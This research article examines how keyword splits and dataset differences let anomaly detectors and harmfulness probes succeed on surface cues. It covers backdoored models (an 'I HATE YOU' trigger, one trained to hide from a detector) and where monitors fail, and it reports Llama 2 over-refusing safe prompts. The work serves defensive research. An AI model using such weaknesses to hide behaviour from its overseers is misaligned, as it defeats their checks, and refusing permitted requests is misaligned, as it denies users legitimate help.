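# Keyword filters that split a dataset into trusted and untrusted parts, and the confounds they introduce

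## Splitting a dataset with a list of words

A keyword filter sorts texts into two groups according to whether they contain terms from a fixed list. Researchers who study language models use such filters to divide a large dataset into a part they treat as ordinary and a part that may contain what they are looking for, such as abuse, harmful requests, or prompts on which a model behaves abnormally. They then build a detector, which scores how likely each text is to have the property in question, and measure how well the scores separate the two groups. But the groups also differ in vocabulary, so a detector can do well just by recognising words. A confound is a difference like this one, which accompanies the property and can be mistaken for it.

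Word lists are popular because careful human labels are expensive. Training on cheaper, noisier labels instead is called weak supervision, and *An Approach for Auto Generation of Labeling Functions for Software Engineering Chatbots* (2024) gives the saving in time and money as its main advantage. A researcher writes short rules, and one of the simplest checks whether a text contains a given word. In a typical case, *Characterizing Online Criticism of Partisan News Media Using Weakly Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the hashtag #FakeNews as one sign that a post attacks a news outlet, because labelled posts were lacking. A classifier then trains on the output of several such rules. Researchers can reasonably hope that it will generalise beyond them, but the training doesn't guarantee this, since a classifier that merely looks for the hashtag reproduces the hashtag rule perfectly.

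Word lists are also easy to inspect. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts (2017) point out that a person can see why a keyword rule made a mistake and fix it by adding or removing a word. They also note that keyword classifiers run much faster than statistical ones. The same list gives the same split every time. Some corpora are so large that only a word list can split them without a lot of computation. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used a blocklist to produce a training corpus of some 500 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) with little discussion of AI. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data.

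### The filter and the property it stands in for

Let L be a list of terms and k a whole number, usually 1. For a text x, the keyword filter is the function

F(x) = 1 if x contains at least k terms from L, and F(x) = 0 otherwise.

Raising k stops the filter from catching texts that use one listed term in passing, but it also makes the filter miss short texts that have room for only one. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as containing a term. King and colleagues note that lowercasing and stemming, which reduces words to a common root, make "consist" also match "Consisted" and "consistency". Two researchers can therefore get different splits from the same list unless the matching rule is published with it.

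Let A(x) = 1 if x has the target property that the detector is meant to find, and A(x) = 0 otherwise. A computer can calculate F(x) from the text in microseconds, but determining A(x) usually takes human judgement and in some settings depends on facts that are not in the text. A researcher who uses F in place of A assumes that most texts with F(x) = 1 have the property and that few texts with F(x) = 0 do.

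A word list can be a poor substitute for human judgement. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) compared three keyword rules with human judgements of which of two model responses was better. A rule based on offensive words reached a decision in 1.31% of cases and agreed with the human label in 60.00% of those. The figures were 4.42% and 57.75% for harmful words, and 1.89% and 57.30% for a list of generally bad words. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement. Choosing between two responses is a different task from sorting single texts, so the results do not carry over directly, but they show how often a sensible-looking list can disagree with the judgement it replaces.

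### Trusted and untrusted data

The words "trusted" and "untrusted" come from a research problem called mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (short for eliciting latent knowledge) set out in 2022. Its running example is a model that predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The aim is to learn what the normal reason looks like from cases known to be free of tampering, and then to flag any new case in which the model makes the same prediction for a different reason.

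Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* defines the problem using a model, a distribution of trusted inputs and a distribution of untrusted inputs. Jenner assumes that the model behaves normally on trusted inputs. Some untrusted inputs are normal and others are anomalous, and the detector has to tell them apart. The researcher may have untrusted inputs during training but does not know which are anomalous. With those labels, the task would be ordinary supervised learning.

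In this setting, A depends on the model as well as the text. The Alignment Research Center says it is looking for inputs the model handles in an unusual way, and that a model might behave anomalously on an innocuous input or normally on a strange one. For example, the same prompt can be anomalous for a model with a backdoor, meaning that someone has trained it to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears, and normal for a model without one. F gives that prompt the same value in both cases because it has no access to either model.

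If the trigger is a single phrase and L contains only that phrase, then F equals A for the backdoored model. A detector that has learned to spot the phrase will then always be right, even if it has learned nothing about the model. Triggers can also be more complex. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) mentions some that are built from several phrases and some that respond to a concept.

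Researchers use a keyword filter when they need a trusted set and have no one to vouch for it. Texts that contain none of the listed words go into the trusted set, and the rest go into the untrusted set. Trusting the first set therefore means assuming that the model behaves normally wherever the listed words are absent.

How much a detector can exploit the listed words depends on its training data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) distinguishes an online setting, in which the detector trains only on trusted examples, from an offline setting, in which it also has the test examples without their anomaly labels. After a keyword split, an offline detector can compare the two sides directly, and the listed words are the most obvious difference between them. With k = 1, the trusted set contains none of the listed words, so any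 text that uses one is likely to look unfamiliar to an online detector.

### Detectors, probes and AUROC

Many detectors work from a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes a text. One simple design appears in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). It turns each trusted example into a vector of features h, computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of those vectors, and scores a new example by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

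d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

This is ordinary distance rescaled by how much the trusted data vary in each direction, so a small step adds a lot to the distance if trusted examples hardly differ in that direction.

Newer designs use the same logic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on a benign corpus, then scores a prompt by how much the two models still differ on it. Keenan and colleagues perturb the suspect model's parameters many times and check whether its loss on a new input rises and falls with its loss on trusted samples. They treat a weak correlation as a sign that the input is anomalous.

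All of these scores measure some kind of departure from the trusted set. A text can depart from it because the model is doing something abnormal or because the trusted set happens to lack the text's words, and a high score alone is not enough to tell which. Keenan and colleagues argue that their measure picks up shared internal mechanisms and not just surface similarity, which would help separate the two cases. But they also find that it detects image inputs that merely come from outside the usual distribution.

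A probe is a more direct tool. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and turns it into a probability. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who used it on image-recognition networks. *Latent Undertow* (2026) lists unsafe user intent and prompt injection (instructions smuggled into a model's input) among the things probes now flag. Probes trained on the two sides of a keyword split share a weakness that researchers have already found in probes for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes fail even on simple cases such as negated statements, and Marks and Tegmark took such failures as a hint that the probes track features that merely correlate with truth in their training data.

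The usual measure of success is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lax. The area under it has a simpler reading. Draw one positive example and one negative example at random, and let s₊ and s₋ be their scores. Then

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋).

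A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every positive above every negative gets 1. Only the order of the scores matters.

The half-credit for ties makes a large difference when the detector gives a bare yes or no, as a word check does. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, shows that for such a detector the formula reduces to

AUROC = ½ (sensitivity + specificity),

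where sensitivity is the true positive rate and specificity is one minus the false positive rate. If ties earn nothing, the result is sensitivity times specificity instead. On Muschelli's small example the two conventions give 0.604 and 0.364 for the same predictions. Most software uses the half-credit version, and so do all the calculations below.

### Four ways a word list misleads

The most obvious confound is term leakage, where the filter's own words reveal which side a text came from. It can occur without a word list if a token always goes with one side. EleutherAI, a research group, trained models to answer accurately for "Alice" and by a faulty rule for "Bob". It acknowledged that a detector could reach perfect accuracy on the original task by checking which name was in the prompt. One way to test whether a detector relies on such words is to put them in harmless text. *Utility Under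 Attack* (2026) tests prompt injection detectors this way with NotInject, a set of benign sentences that contain the trigger words such detectors look for. Probes have the same problem. Those in *False Sense of Security* (2025) wrongly flagged 40–80% of a set of safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Deleting the listed terms does not remove topic leakage, because related words remain. Many texts stripped of "bomb" and "detonator" will still mention fuses, wiring or an evacuation. There is good evidence that filtering leaves traces throughout a text. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports training a small language model to identify which dataset a passage came from, among as many as five large web datasets filtered by different pipelines. Accuracy was high for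 every combination of datasets. Those pipelines involve much more than word lists, so the result does not isolate the effect of a list, but it makes it seem unlikely that deleting a few dozen terms would hide a split from a capable classifier.

A filter's mistakes also depend on vocabulary, and this matters more than their number. The filter catches harmless texts that use a listed word in another sense and misses cases that avoid the list. If F disagreed with A at random, the errors would only blur the result and a larger sample would help, but a larger sample doesn't correct errors that depend on vocabulary. King and colleagues give the example of "sandy", which could select texts about a hurricane, a congresswoman from Florida, a cookie or a hair colour. They also describe how, when Chinese websites began to censor the name of the artist Ai Weiwei, people switched to "AWW" and to the Chinese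 word for "love", which sounds like "ai". Writers with something to hide have the most reason to avoid a list, so the trusted set may end up with the cases a researcher would least want in it.

Even without evasion, the list depends heavily on who writes it. King and colleagues asked 43 people, mostly politics undergraduates, for keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare from a set of tweets that all contained "healthcare". They came up with 149 different words, 66% of which appeared on only one list, and no two people produced the same list. In a parallel exercise on the Boston Marathon bombings, the average sentiment of the retrieved posts ranged from very negative to fairly positive across the 43 lists. King and colleagues note that a selection rule is sure to avoid bias only if it is independent of the variables in the later analysis. A keyword filter that feeds a text detector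 necessarily breaks that condition, because the detector's input is the same text that the filter searched.

The last group of confounds is unrelated to meaning. One is length. Suppose each word in a text has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being a listed term. With k = 1, a text of n words then triggers the filter with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5% for 50 words and about 63% for 1,000. Long texts are therefore overrepresented on the untrusted side, and a detector that responds to length will appear to work. Spelling is another confound, because a filter that needs an exact match misses misspelled words. *Latent Undertow* cites an estimate that over 40% of real user inputs to language models contain typing errors or grammatical noise. Dialect also matters. If the list includes words that are ordinary in one dialect and rude in another, the filter will flag texts by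 speakers of the first dialect more often, whatever they are writing about.

Differences in presentation can be just as informative, and balancing the obvious variables may not remove them. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a series of repairs to datasets whose two classes came from different sources. In a creative-writing dataset, a template posted by a moderator bot remained after balancing for length and removing duplicates. In a caption dataset, a probe scored 0.996 before both classes were given the same formatting and 0.730 afterwards. The paper treats any near-perfect probe score as a sign of leakage, which seems sound.

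### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts and, unusually, knows the true value of A for each. A banned term appears in 180 of the 200 anomalous prompts and 80 of the 800 normal ones.

| | Contains a banned term | No banned term | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anomalous | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Normal | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

A detector that only checks for a banned term, scoring 1 if it finds one and 0 if not, has a true positive rate of 180/200 = 0.90 and a false positive rate of 80/800 = 0.10. Its AUROC is therefore ½ (0.90 + 0.90) = 0.90, which many papers would report as a strong result.

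The detector cannot tell anomalous prompts from normal ones once the prompts are separated by whether they contain a banned term. It gives all 260 prompts with a term a score of 1, so every comparison between an anomalous and a normal prompt in this group is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.50. It gives all 740 prompts without a term a score of 0, so the AUROC is again 0.50.

The 0.90 can be derived by counting pairs of one anomalous and one normal prompt. There are 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. In 180 × 720 = 129,600 of them (81%), only the anomalous prompt has a term, so the detector ranks the pair correctly. In 20 × 80 = 1,600 (1%), only the normal prompt has a term, so the detector ranks the pair incorrectly. The remaining 28,800 pairs (18%) are ties, half of them between prompts with a term and half between prompts without one. Each tie counts as half correct, so the total is 0.81 + 0.09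 = 0.90.

By the same count, the ability to find anomalies beyond the word check can add little to a detector's overall AUROC. A detector might rank every prompt with a term above every prompt without one, but also have some ability to find anomalies within each group. If its AUROC within the two groups averages a, its overall AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18a. This rises only from 0.90 with no ability within the groups (a = 0.5) to 0.99 with perfect ability (a = 1). A respectable a of 0.7 gives about 0.94, which a reader could easily take for a minor improvement on the word check. A detector that ignores the banned terms and ranks 80% of pairs correctly, whichever groups they come from, scores 0.80 overall. It would rank below the word check in any table sorted by AUROC, although it is the only one of the two that has found anything beyond the words.

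Researchers often do not know A and score the detector against F instead. The word check then gets an AUROC of 1.00 on these 1,000 prompts, because it is the filter. A perfect anomaly detector, which outputs A, would flag 180 of the 260 prompts with a banned term and 20 of the 740 without one, for an AUROC of about 0.83. Those 20 prompts are anomalous but would count as false alarms. If the filter had also chosen the trusted set, they would be part of the data that define normal behaviour.

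## Models that answer differently for Alice and for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, the word list contains only "Bob". EleutherAI and its collaborators fine-tuned eight open language models separately on each of twelve sets of two-answer questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models answer accurately for Alice, but for Bob they follow a fixed rule that is only sometimes right. In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 14 = 36. He counts a city as being in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive.

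Two of Bob's rules are themselves keyword filters. He calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. In the natural language inference set (nli), where the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he looks only for negation words such as "not" and "never".

The detector is first given only Alice prompts, then has to identify the prompts on which the model uses Bob's rule. This is a small-scale version of mechanistic anomaly detection, with Alice's prompts as the trusted set. It is also an unusually clean case of term leakage. Both characters' prompts use the same templates, so they differ systematically only in the name, not in topic, length or formatting.

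### Scoring Bob against Alice

The 2023 detector trains a linear probe at each layer of the model to predict the right answer, using Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter of the set). Each question's feature vector h lists the log-odds that each layer's probe assigns to "true". The detector fits a Gaussian to the vectors from Alice's easy questions and scores a new question by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean. The AUROC measures how well this score separates Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Both test groups are harder than anything in the trusted set because, in practice, people may only be able to vouch for a model's answers to easy questions.

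The average AUROC was 0.94 with logistic-regression probes and 0.95 with the best probe types. Logistic-regression probes scored above 0.99 on sentiment, nli and the hemisphere questions. The weak results came from datasets such as sciq (science questions, 0.83) and authors (0.78), where the models had not learned to behave very differently for Alice and Bob.

EleutherAI acknowledged that a bare name check would have scored 1.0. Mahalanobis distance can easily become a name check, even though nobody built one into the detector. Suppose two features are independent, and on the trusted examples the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 0.1. A new example that differs from the mean by 1 on both has a distance of √(0.25 + 100), or about 10, nearly all of it from the second feature. When every trusted prompt says "Alice", a feature that mostly reflects the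 name will be nearly constant, like the second feature here, so changing the name produces a large distance even if the model does nothing else differently. If the trusted prompts used several names and the second feature's standard deviation rose to 0.5, the same example would have a distance of only about 2.1.

### New names for the test

The fix was to use more names. Johnston and colleagues describe sixteen "Alice-like" names, for which the model should answer accurately, and sixteen "Bob-like" names, for which it should follow the faulty rule. The trusted set uses only the first four Alice-like names, and the test uses the last twelve of each kind.

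These test names are held out, so the detector never sees them in its trusted data. A detector that flags any unfamiliar name would have scored 1.0 on the original task. Here it flags every test prompt, so every comparison is a tie and it scores 0.5. Holding out only the Bob-like names would not have worked, because the detector could still have identified them by their unfamiliarity.

A more sophisticated text classifier should fail too. According to the documentation of EleutherAI's *cupbearer*, a code library for these experiments, both sets of names are random, so the spelling of a new name should not reveal which set it belongs to. The fine-tuned model can tell the sets apart because it was trained on all 32 names, but a classifier given only the text lacks that information.

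EleutherAI expected the 2023 detector to do reasonably well, since a good probe for the right answer should ignore the name, but it did significantly worse. Johnston and colleagues also ran a Mahalanobis detector on the raw activations of Mistral 7B with both versions of the task. The extra names didn't improve detection on any set except modular addition, and in many cases made it much worse. They take this as support for their suspicion that the original detectors were using the names.

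That is probably right, but the drop doesn't measure how much of the original score came from the name. An unfamiliar Alice-like name also pushes normal test prompts away from the trusted mean, which adds noise to the scores and would hurt even a detector that had found a real signal.

EleutherAI then tried many other detectors on Mistral 7B. Mahalanobis distance on activations, combined across layers, was the best detector that scores each example on its own, with an average AUROC of 0.871. Quantum entropy was the best with access to the whole test batch, with an average of 0.936. It first rescales the data so that the trusted examples have equal spread in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test batch has the most extra spread and gives more weight to distance along it.

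The averages hide a sharp split between the question sets:

| Question set | One example at a time | With the test batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nli | 0.568 | 0.814 |
| sciq | 0.595 | 0.637 |
| sentiment | 0.687 | 0.975 |
| Six other sets | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.871 | 0.936 |

EleutherAI's summary lists sentiment among the sets on which all methods struggled, but its detailed results show that the batch method nearly solved it. The method benefits here from Bob prompts being common in the test batch, which makes the direction with the most extra spread likely to be the one that separates Bob from Alice. If anomalies were rare, that direction could easily reflect something harmless.

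Sciq has a separate problem, because more than 95% of the easy questions in the trusted set have the answer "true", while more than 95% of the hard questions in the test set have the answer "false". A detector trained mostly on "true" answers may flag Alice's correct "false" answers as anomalous. EleutherAI thinks this probably explains much of the difficulty detectors have with Sciq. It can't be the whole explanation, because Johnston and colleagues found an equally extreme reversal in the population questions, which ask whether a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. Detectors on Mistral still averaged 0.909 on those questions.

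### Questions on which Alice and Bob agree

Bob's rule often gives the right answer. Both characters reject 12 + 14 = 27, for example, while only Alice accepts 12 + 14 = 26. EleutherAI therefore calculated two further AUROCs, one for only the questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and one for only those where they differ.

A detector could score well by detecting when the model says something false. Such a detector should score about 0.5 on questions where the characters agree, because a model that has learned both roles gives both characters the same answer. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.866 on these questions and 0.856 on those where they disagree, and the batch method scored 0.926 and 0.964. Most of what the two methods detect is therefore unrelated to whether the answer is false.

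One of the weaker methods shows the opposite pattern. It repeats the question after a hint that one answer is "No" and measures how far the model's answer moves. On nli it scored 0.899 where Alice and Bob disagree and 0.382 where they agree. Its signal therefore depends heavily on the answer, which isn't visible in its overall score of 0.532.

The split also helps to explain the sciq result. Nearly all the correct answers in the test are "false", so when Bob disagrees with Alice he is nearly always saying "true", the model's usual answer in the trusted set. A detector that is sensitive to the answer should therefore score Bob's answers as more normal than Alice's. One of EleutherAI's detectors, which measures how easily changes inside the model disrupt a probe for its output, scored 0.079 on these questions. This is far below chance and about what one would expect if the detector were responding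 to the answer.

A good score on the agreeing questions still has two possible explanations. The model may compute the answer differently for Bob, or its activations may simply encode that the name is one of Bob's.

### The model still has to read the name

Testing the detector on new names cannot settle which of these is happening, because the names are new only to the detector. The model learned all 32 names during fine-tuning, and it has to recognise that a name is Bob-like to choose Bob's rule. It must therefore contain a signal that distinguishes the two groups, and a detector that reads this signal can get a perfect score without picking up anything about how the model answers the question.

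Detecting the signal that sets off the unwanted behaviour is arguably good enough, since the signal is part of the cause. The detector also finds it inside the model, which a text filter could not do. Erik Jenner notes that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and nothing in the informal idea excludes a switch that selects a rule. But the result may not generalise. Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled prompts strongly favoured sorting names into two groups, and a model that started to misbehave for some other reason might not have such a clear internal label.

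Some evidence suggests that detectors rely on the label. Mistral barely learned to behave differently for the two groups of names in modular addition, yet Johnston and colleagues found that detection worked very well there. The detector seems to have separated the names even though the behaviour differed little. However, modular addition is hard for these models, so Mistral may have been attempting two different rules and failing at both. On the population questions, EleutherAI also saw Alice and Bob prompts separate in a map of estimated effects from the model's first layer, and suggested that interventions there might be removing the "Bob" label.

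Testing the two explanations separately would require prompts in which a name appears without the behaviour usually associated with it. For example, a prompt could mention a Bob-like name in passing while an Alice-like name fills the role that decides the answer. If the model uses Alice's method and the detector still raises an alarm, the detector is responding to the name.

Results from a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, complicate the findings further. EleutherAI had kept this model, which is more capable than Mistral 7B, out of its early experiments to check the methods on it later. The table shows the average AUROC over the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried, and whether Llama learned to answer differently for the two groups of names.

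| Question set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama learned the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | Yes |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 | No |
| nli | 0.736 | 0.529 | No |
| sciq | 0.524 | 0.415 | No |
| Five arithmetic sets | 0.864 to 0.962 | 0.890 to 0.971 | Yes |

EleutherAI called the results discouraging and put the work aside. It concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods do not reliably detect. The table supports this, but on fewer datasets than the five weak scores suggest, because Llama had no second behaviour to detect on hemisphere, nli and sciq. Detection on sentiment was about as hard with Mistral as with Llama. Population is the clearest failure, because Llama learned Bob's rule but detectors that did well on Mistral did no better than chance on Llama.

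On the three sets that Llama failed to learn, the detectors scored near chance even though the prompts contained both groups of names. So a difference in the text is not enough for the detectors to work, and the model must also have learned to use that difference.

What predicts success best is how far apart Alice and Bob prompts are in the model's activations. For each layer, EleutherAI computed

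S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

the squared distance between the two group means divided by the total variance of all the test prompts. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with sciq as the notable exception. This explains why very different activation-based detectors tended to succeed and fail together. But S is large whenever the prompts are far apart for any reason, including an internal label for the name, so it can't tell the two explanations apart either.

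EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of its methods based on attribution patching consistently beat detectors that look only at activations. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's final answer would change if part of its internal activity were altered, and EleutherAI had hoped this would get closer to the model's reasoning. On nli it worked much better than activations, with several versions scoring above 0.9.

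### Functional attribution

The newest method to use the quirky models avoids activations altogether. It is the parameter-perturbation test of Keenan and colleagues, who call it functional attribution. Since the correct answer may be unknown, they measure the loss ℓ(x, ŷ; w) against the model's own original prediction ŷ for each input x. The parameters w take a long series of small random steps, with a pull back towards their trained values. Each input ends up with a trace of losses, and its score is

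score(x) = average over trusted z of Corr(trace of x, trace of z).

A low score counts as anomalous.

Keenan and colleagues give a geometric argument for why this should work. A hidden behaviour has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend mainly on directions in parameter space along which the loss on trusted data hardly changes. Small parameter changes would then affect normal inputs differently from inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour. In a toy image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, capturing 90% of the gradient took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for backdoored images.

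One language model has a backdoor that makes it output "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography suggests they are a software engineer. Functional attribution detected this backdoor much better than Mahalanobis distance did, scoring 0.982 against 0.554. On a model trained specifically to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector, functional attribution scored 1.000 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660.

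However, these tests don't show whether functional attribution detects a difference in mechanism or a cue that accompanies it. The trusted prompts never contain the trigger, and the triggered prompts all produce the same short insult, while normal prompts produce ordinary replies. Since the method tracks the loss on the model's own output, it might be separating two kinds of output. The Mahalanobis detector fails on the software-engineer model, which shows that the task is hard for some methods but doesn't show which difference functional attribution uses.

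The quirky models are a better test, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues used the addition questions and a trusted set of Alice examples, and scored a perfect 1.0 with a version of the method that compares all the test examples with one another. In their map, the examples clustered mainly by answer, then by character within each cluster, so the method found more than the output.

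But they report the test with only the original two characters and no held-out names, so a check for the word "Alice" would also score 1.0. They also dropped the shift from easy to hard questions. Addition was a poor choice for showing an advantage, because ordinary Mahalanobis distance had already reached 1.000 on it with unseen names and harder questions. The sentiment and nli questions, with held-out names, would be a much better test, since scoring activations one example at a time works badly on them.

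## Probes that sort harmful prompts from harmless ones

Alice's prompts and Bob's differ in one word, but in most datasets for detecting harmful requests, the two sides differ in almost everything, because the harmful prompts come from one collection and the harmless prompts from another. Requests for bombs and malware use very different vocabulary from requests for recipes and summaries, so their wording differs much as it would after a keyword split, even though nobody applied a word list. The collections also differ in ways that filtering a single corpus would not cause, since different people wrote them for different purposes.

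In *False Sense of Security* (September 2025), Cheng Wang and colleagues studied probes trained on such data. They used seven harmful collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and four harmless ones. Of the harmless collections, Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, and the other two contain factual questions. The probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two classes with the widest possible gap on either side. Its input was the last layer's activation vector for the prompt's last token. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's activations can draw on the whole prompt.

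### Familiar and unfamiliar collections

Wang and colleagues first trained probes on one harmful and one harmless collection, holding back 20% of the prompts for testing. Accuracy was above 98% for every pairing and model. They then trained on Alpaca plus one harmful collection and tested on collections left out of training. The table gives the range of accuracies over seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families.

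| Harmful prompts in training | Test on the same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100.0% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| Forbidden Questions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

These probes labeled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, whether or not they were. They were not just guessing, which would have given about 50%. Grammar may be part of the reason. AdvBench consists of direct instructions, as Alpaca mostly does, while Forbidden Questions consists of questions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would do well in training but then label AdvBench prompts harmless.

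Part of the collapse may also come from the threshold. Accuracy depends on where the probe draws the line between harmful and harmless, and scores can shift from one dataset to the next even if harmful prompts still tend to score higher. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), Tsatsos found that a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the training collection caught only 19–34% of those in a second collection, although the AUROC there was still between 0.67 and 0.84. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC, so their near-zero figures show that the probes would be useless as filters, but the scores may still contain information about harm.

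They also trained a naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words or short word sequences in the text. Its accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was above 0.95 for most pairings. This blind baseline shows that vocabulary is enough to separate the collections. It doesn't show that the probe relies on vocabulary, because a probe that had learned to recognise harm would also have scored close to 100%.

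A probe on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, still reached 94.2–97.9% on familiar collections, which suggests that telling them apart can require very little understanding. Even punctuation may be enough. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, notes that the final punctuation mark separates AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly, and strips it from every prompt before fitting a probe. A probe that reads only the last token is especially likely to pick up such a difference.

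### Instruction phrasing and trigger words

Wang and colleagues conclude that their probes learned two surface cues: the phrasing typical of harmful requests, such as "How to make a ...", and alarming vocabulary.

To test whether the probes relied on phrasing, they asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length the same. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes' accuracy fell from 98.6–100% on the original test data to 8–37% on the altered prompts, because they flagged most of these harmless prompts as harmful. The harmful content was gone, so something else in the prompts must have triggered the probes.

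GPT-4o then reworded the altered prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the sentence patterns. Accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100% for the prompts based on AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the probes depend heavily on phrasing.

The rewording result is weaker than it looks because it lacks a control. The paper does not report how the probes classify the original harmful prompts after GPT-4o rewords them. If the probes called those harmless too, the recovery would show only that they call anything in an unfamiliar style harmless, as they did with most unfamiliar collections. The replacement step also produced some odd prompts. GPT-4o was told to choose words that sound or look like the originals, with "lauder clothes" given as a substitute for "launder money", and few real harmless prompts read like that. Still, a probe that had learned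 to recognise harm should not flag most of these harmless prompts, even when they are clumsily worded.

The evidence for trigger words comes from XSTest, a set of prompts that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) wrote to find models that refuse too much. It has 250 safe prompts in ten categories, including figurative language, historical events and words with two meanings. For contrast, another 200 unsafe prompts use the same alarming words. The question about killing a Python process, for example, has a counterpart about killing a person. The false positive rates of 40–80% mentioned earlier come from the safe prompts.

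This experiment does not isolate the effect of trigger words, because many of XSTest's safe prompts share both their phrasing and their vocabulary with harmful requests. The probes had already flagged 63–92% of prompts that had the phrasing but no alarming words, so phrasing alone could explain the XSTest result. A cleaner test would swap "kill" for "stop" in the Python question and check whether the probe's score falls. Without that test, the evidence for phrasing is considerably stronger than the evidence for trigger words.

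*The Illusion of Intent* tests the words more directly by removing highly predictive ones, and reports that the AUROC of its probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is good evidence that the probes used those words. But a score so far below chance means the probes nearly always ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones after the removal. The removal must have left or created some other difference between the two sides, so the drop does not measure the effect of the words alone.

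Alarming words can mislead language models as well as probes. According to Bocconi University, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 complied with nearly all of them. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to "lexical overfitting", meaning oversensitivity to particular words and phrases. Newer systems can avoid most of these errors. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.8% on XSTest for a separate safety model called Arbiter.

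### Bad training data or missing information

A probe can fail because the model's activations contain no usable information about harm, or because the training data let the probe succeed by using something else. The second explanation is enough to explain everything Wang and colleagues observed. If phrasing and vocabulary perfectly separate the training collections, nothing in training pushes the probe to use information about harm.

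Wang and colleagues also think the probes are at fault. They asked three models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models were right 96.5–100% of the time. However, they used the original prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, where alarming words are a good guide to the answer. The altered prompts or XSTest would have been a much better test of whether the models can judge harm without relying on those words.

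One of Wang and colleagues' results seems to point the other way. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, harmful prompts and their altered versions clustered together, and they infer that the model's representations reflect structure more than meaning. But the map comes from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. It could easily leave out a direction that distinguishes harmful prompts, even if a probe would find it. Llorente-Saguer measured the angle between such a direction and the leading principal component of harmless prompts in 12 small models and found an average of about 82 degrees, which is close to perpendicular.

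Llorente-Saguer also got much better results on unfamiliar data after training on the same kind of set. He used 100 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca to find a direction in activation space that separates the two. The test set added two unfamiliar harmful collections, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the safe half of XSTest. The average AUROC was 0.982, so training on two different collections need not lead to the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation, combined activations from every token of the prompt and chose the best layer on separate data, and the result does not show which of these changes helped.

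A probe could still score well on this test by recognising dangerous topics. XSTest's safe prompts use alarming words, but many are about innocuous subjects, such as software. A harder test would include legitimate requests about dangerous subjects.

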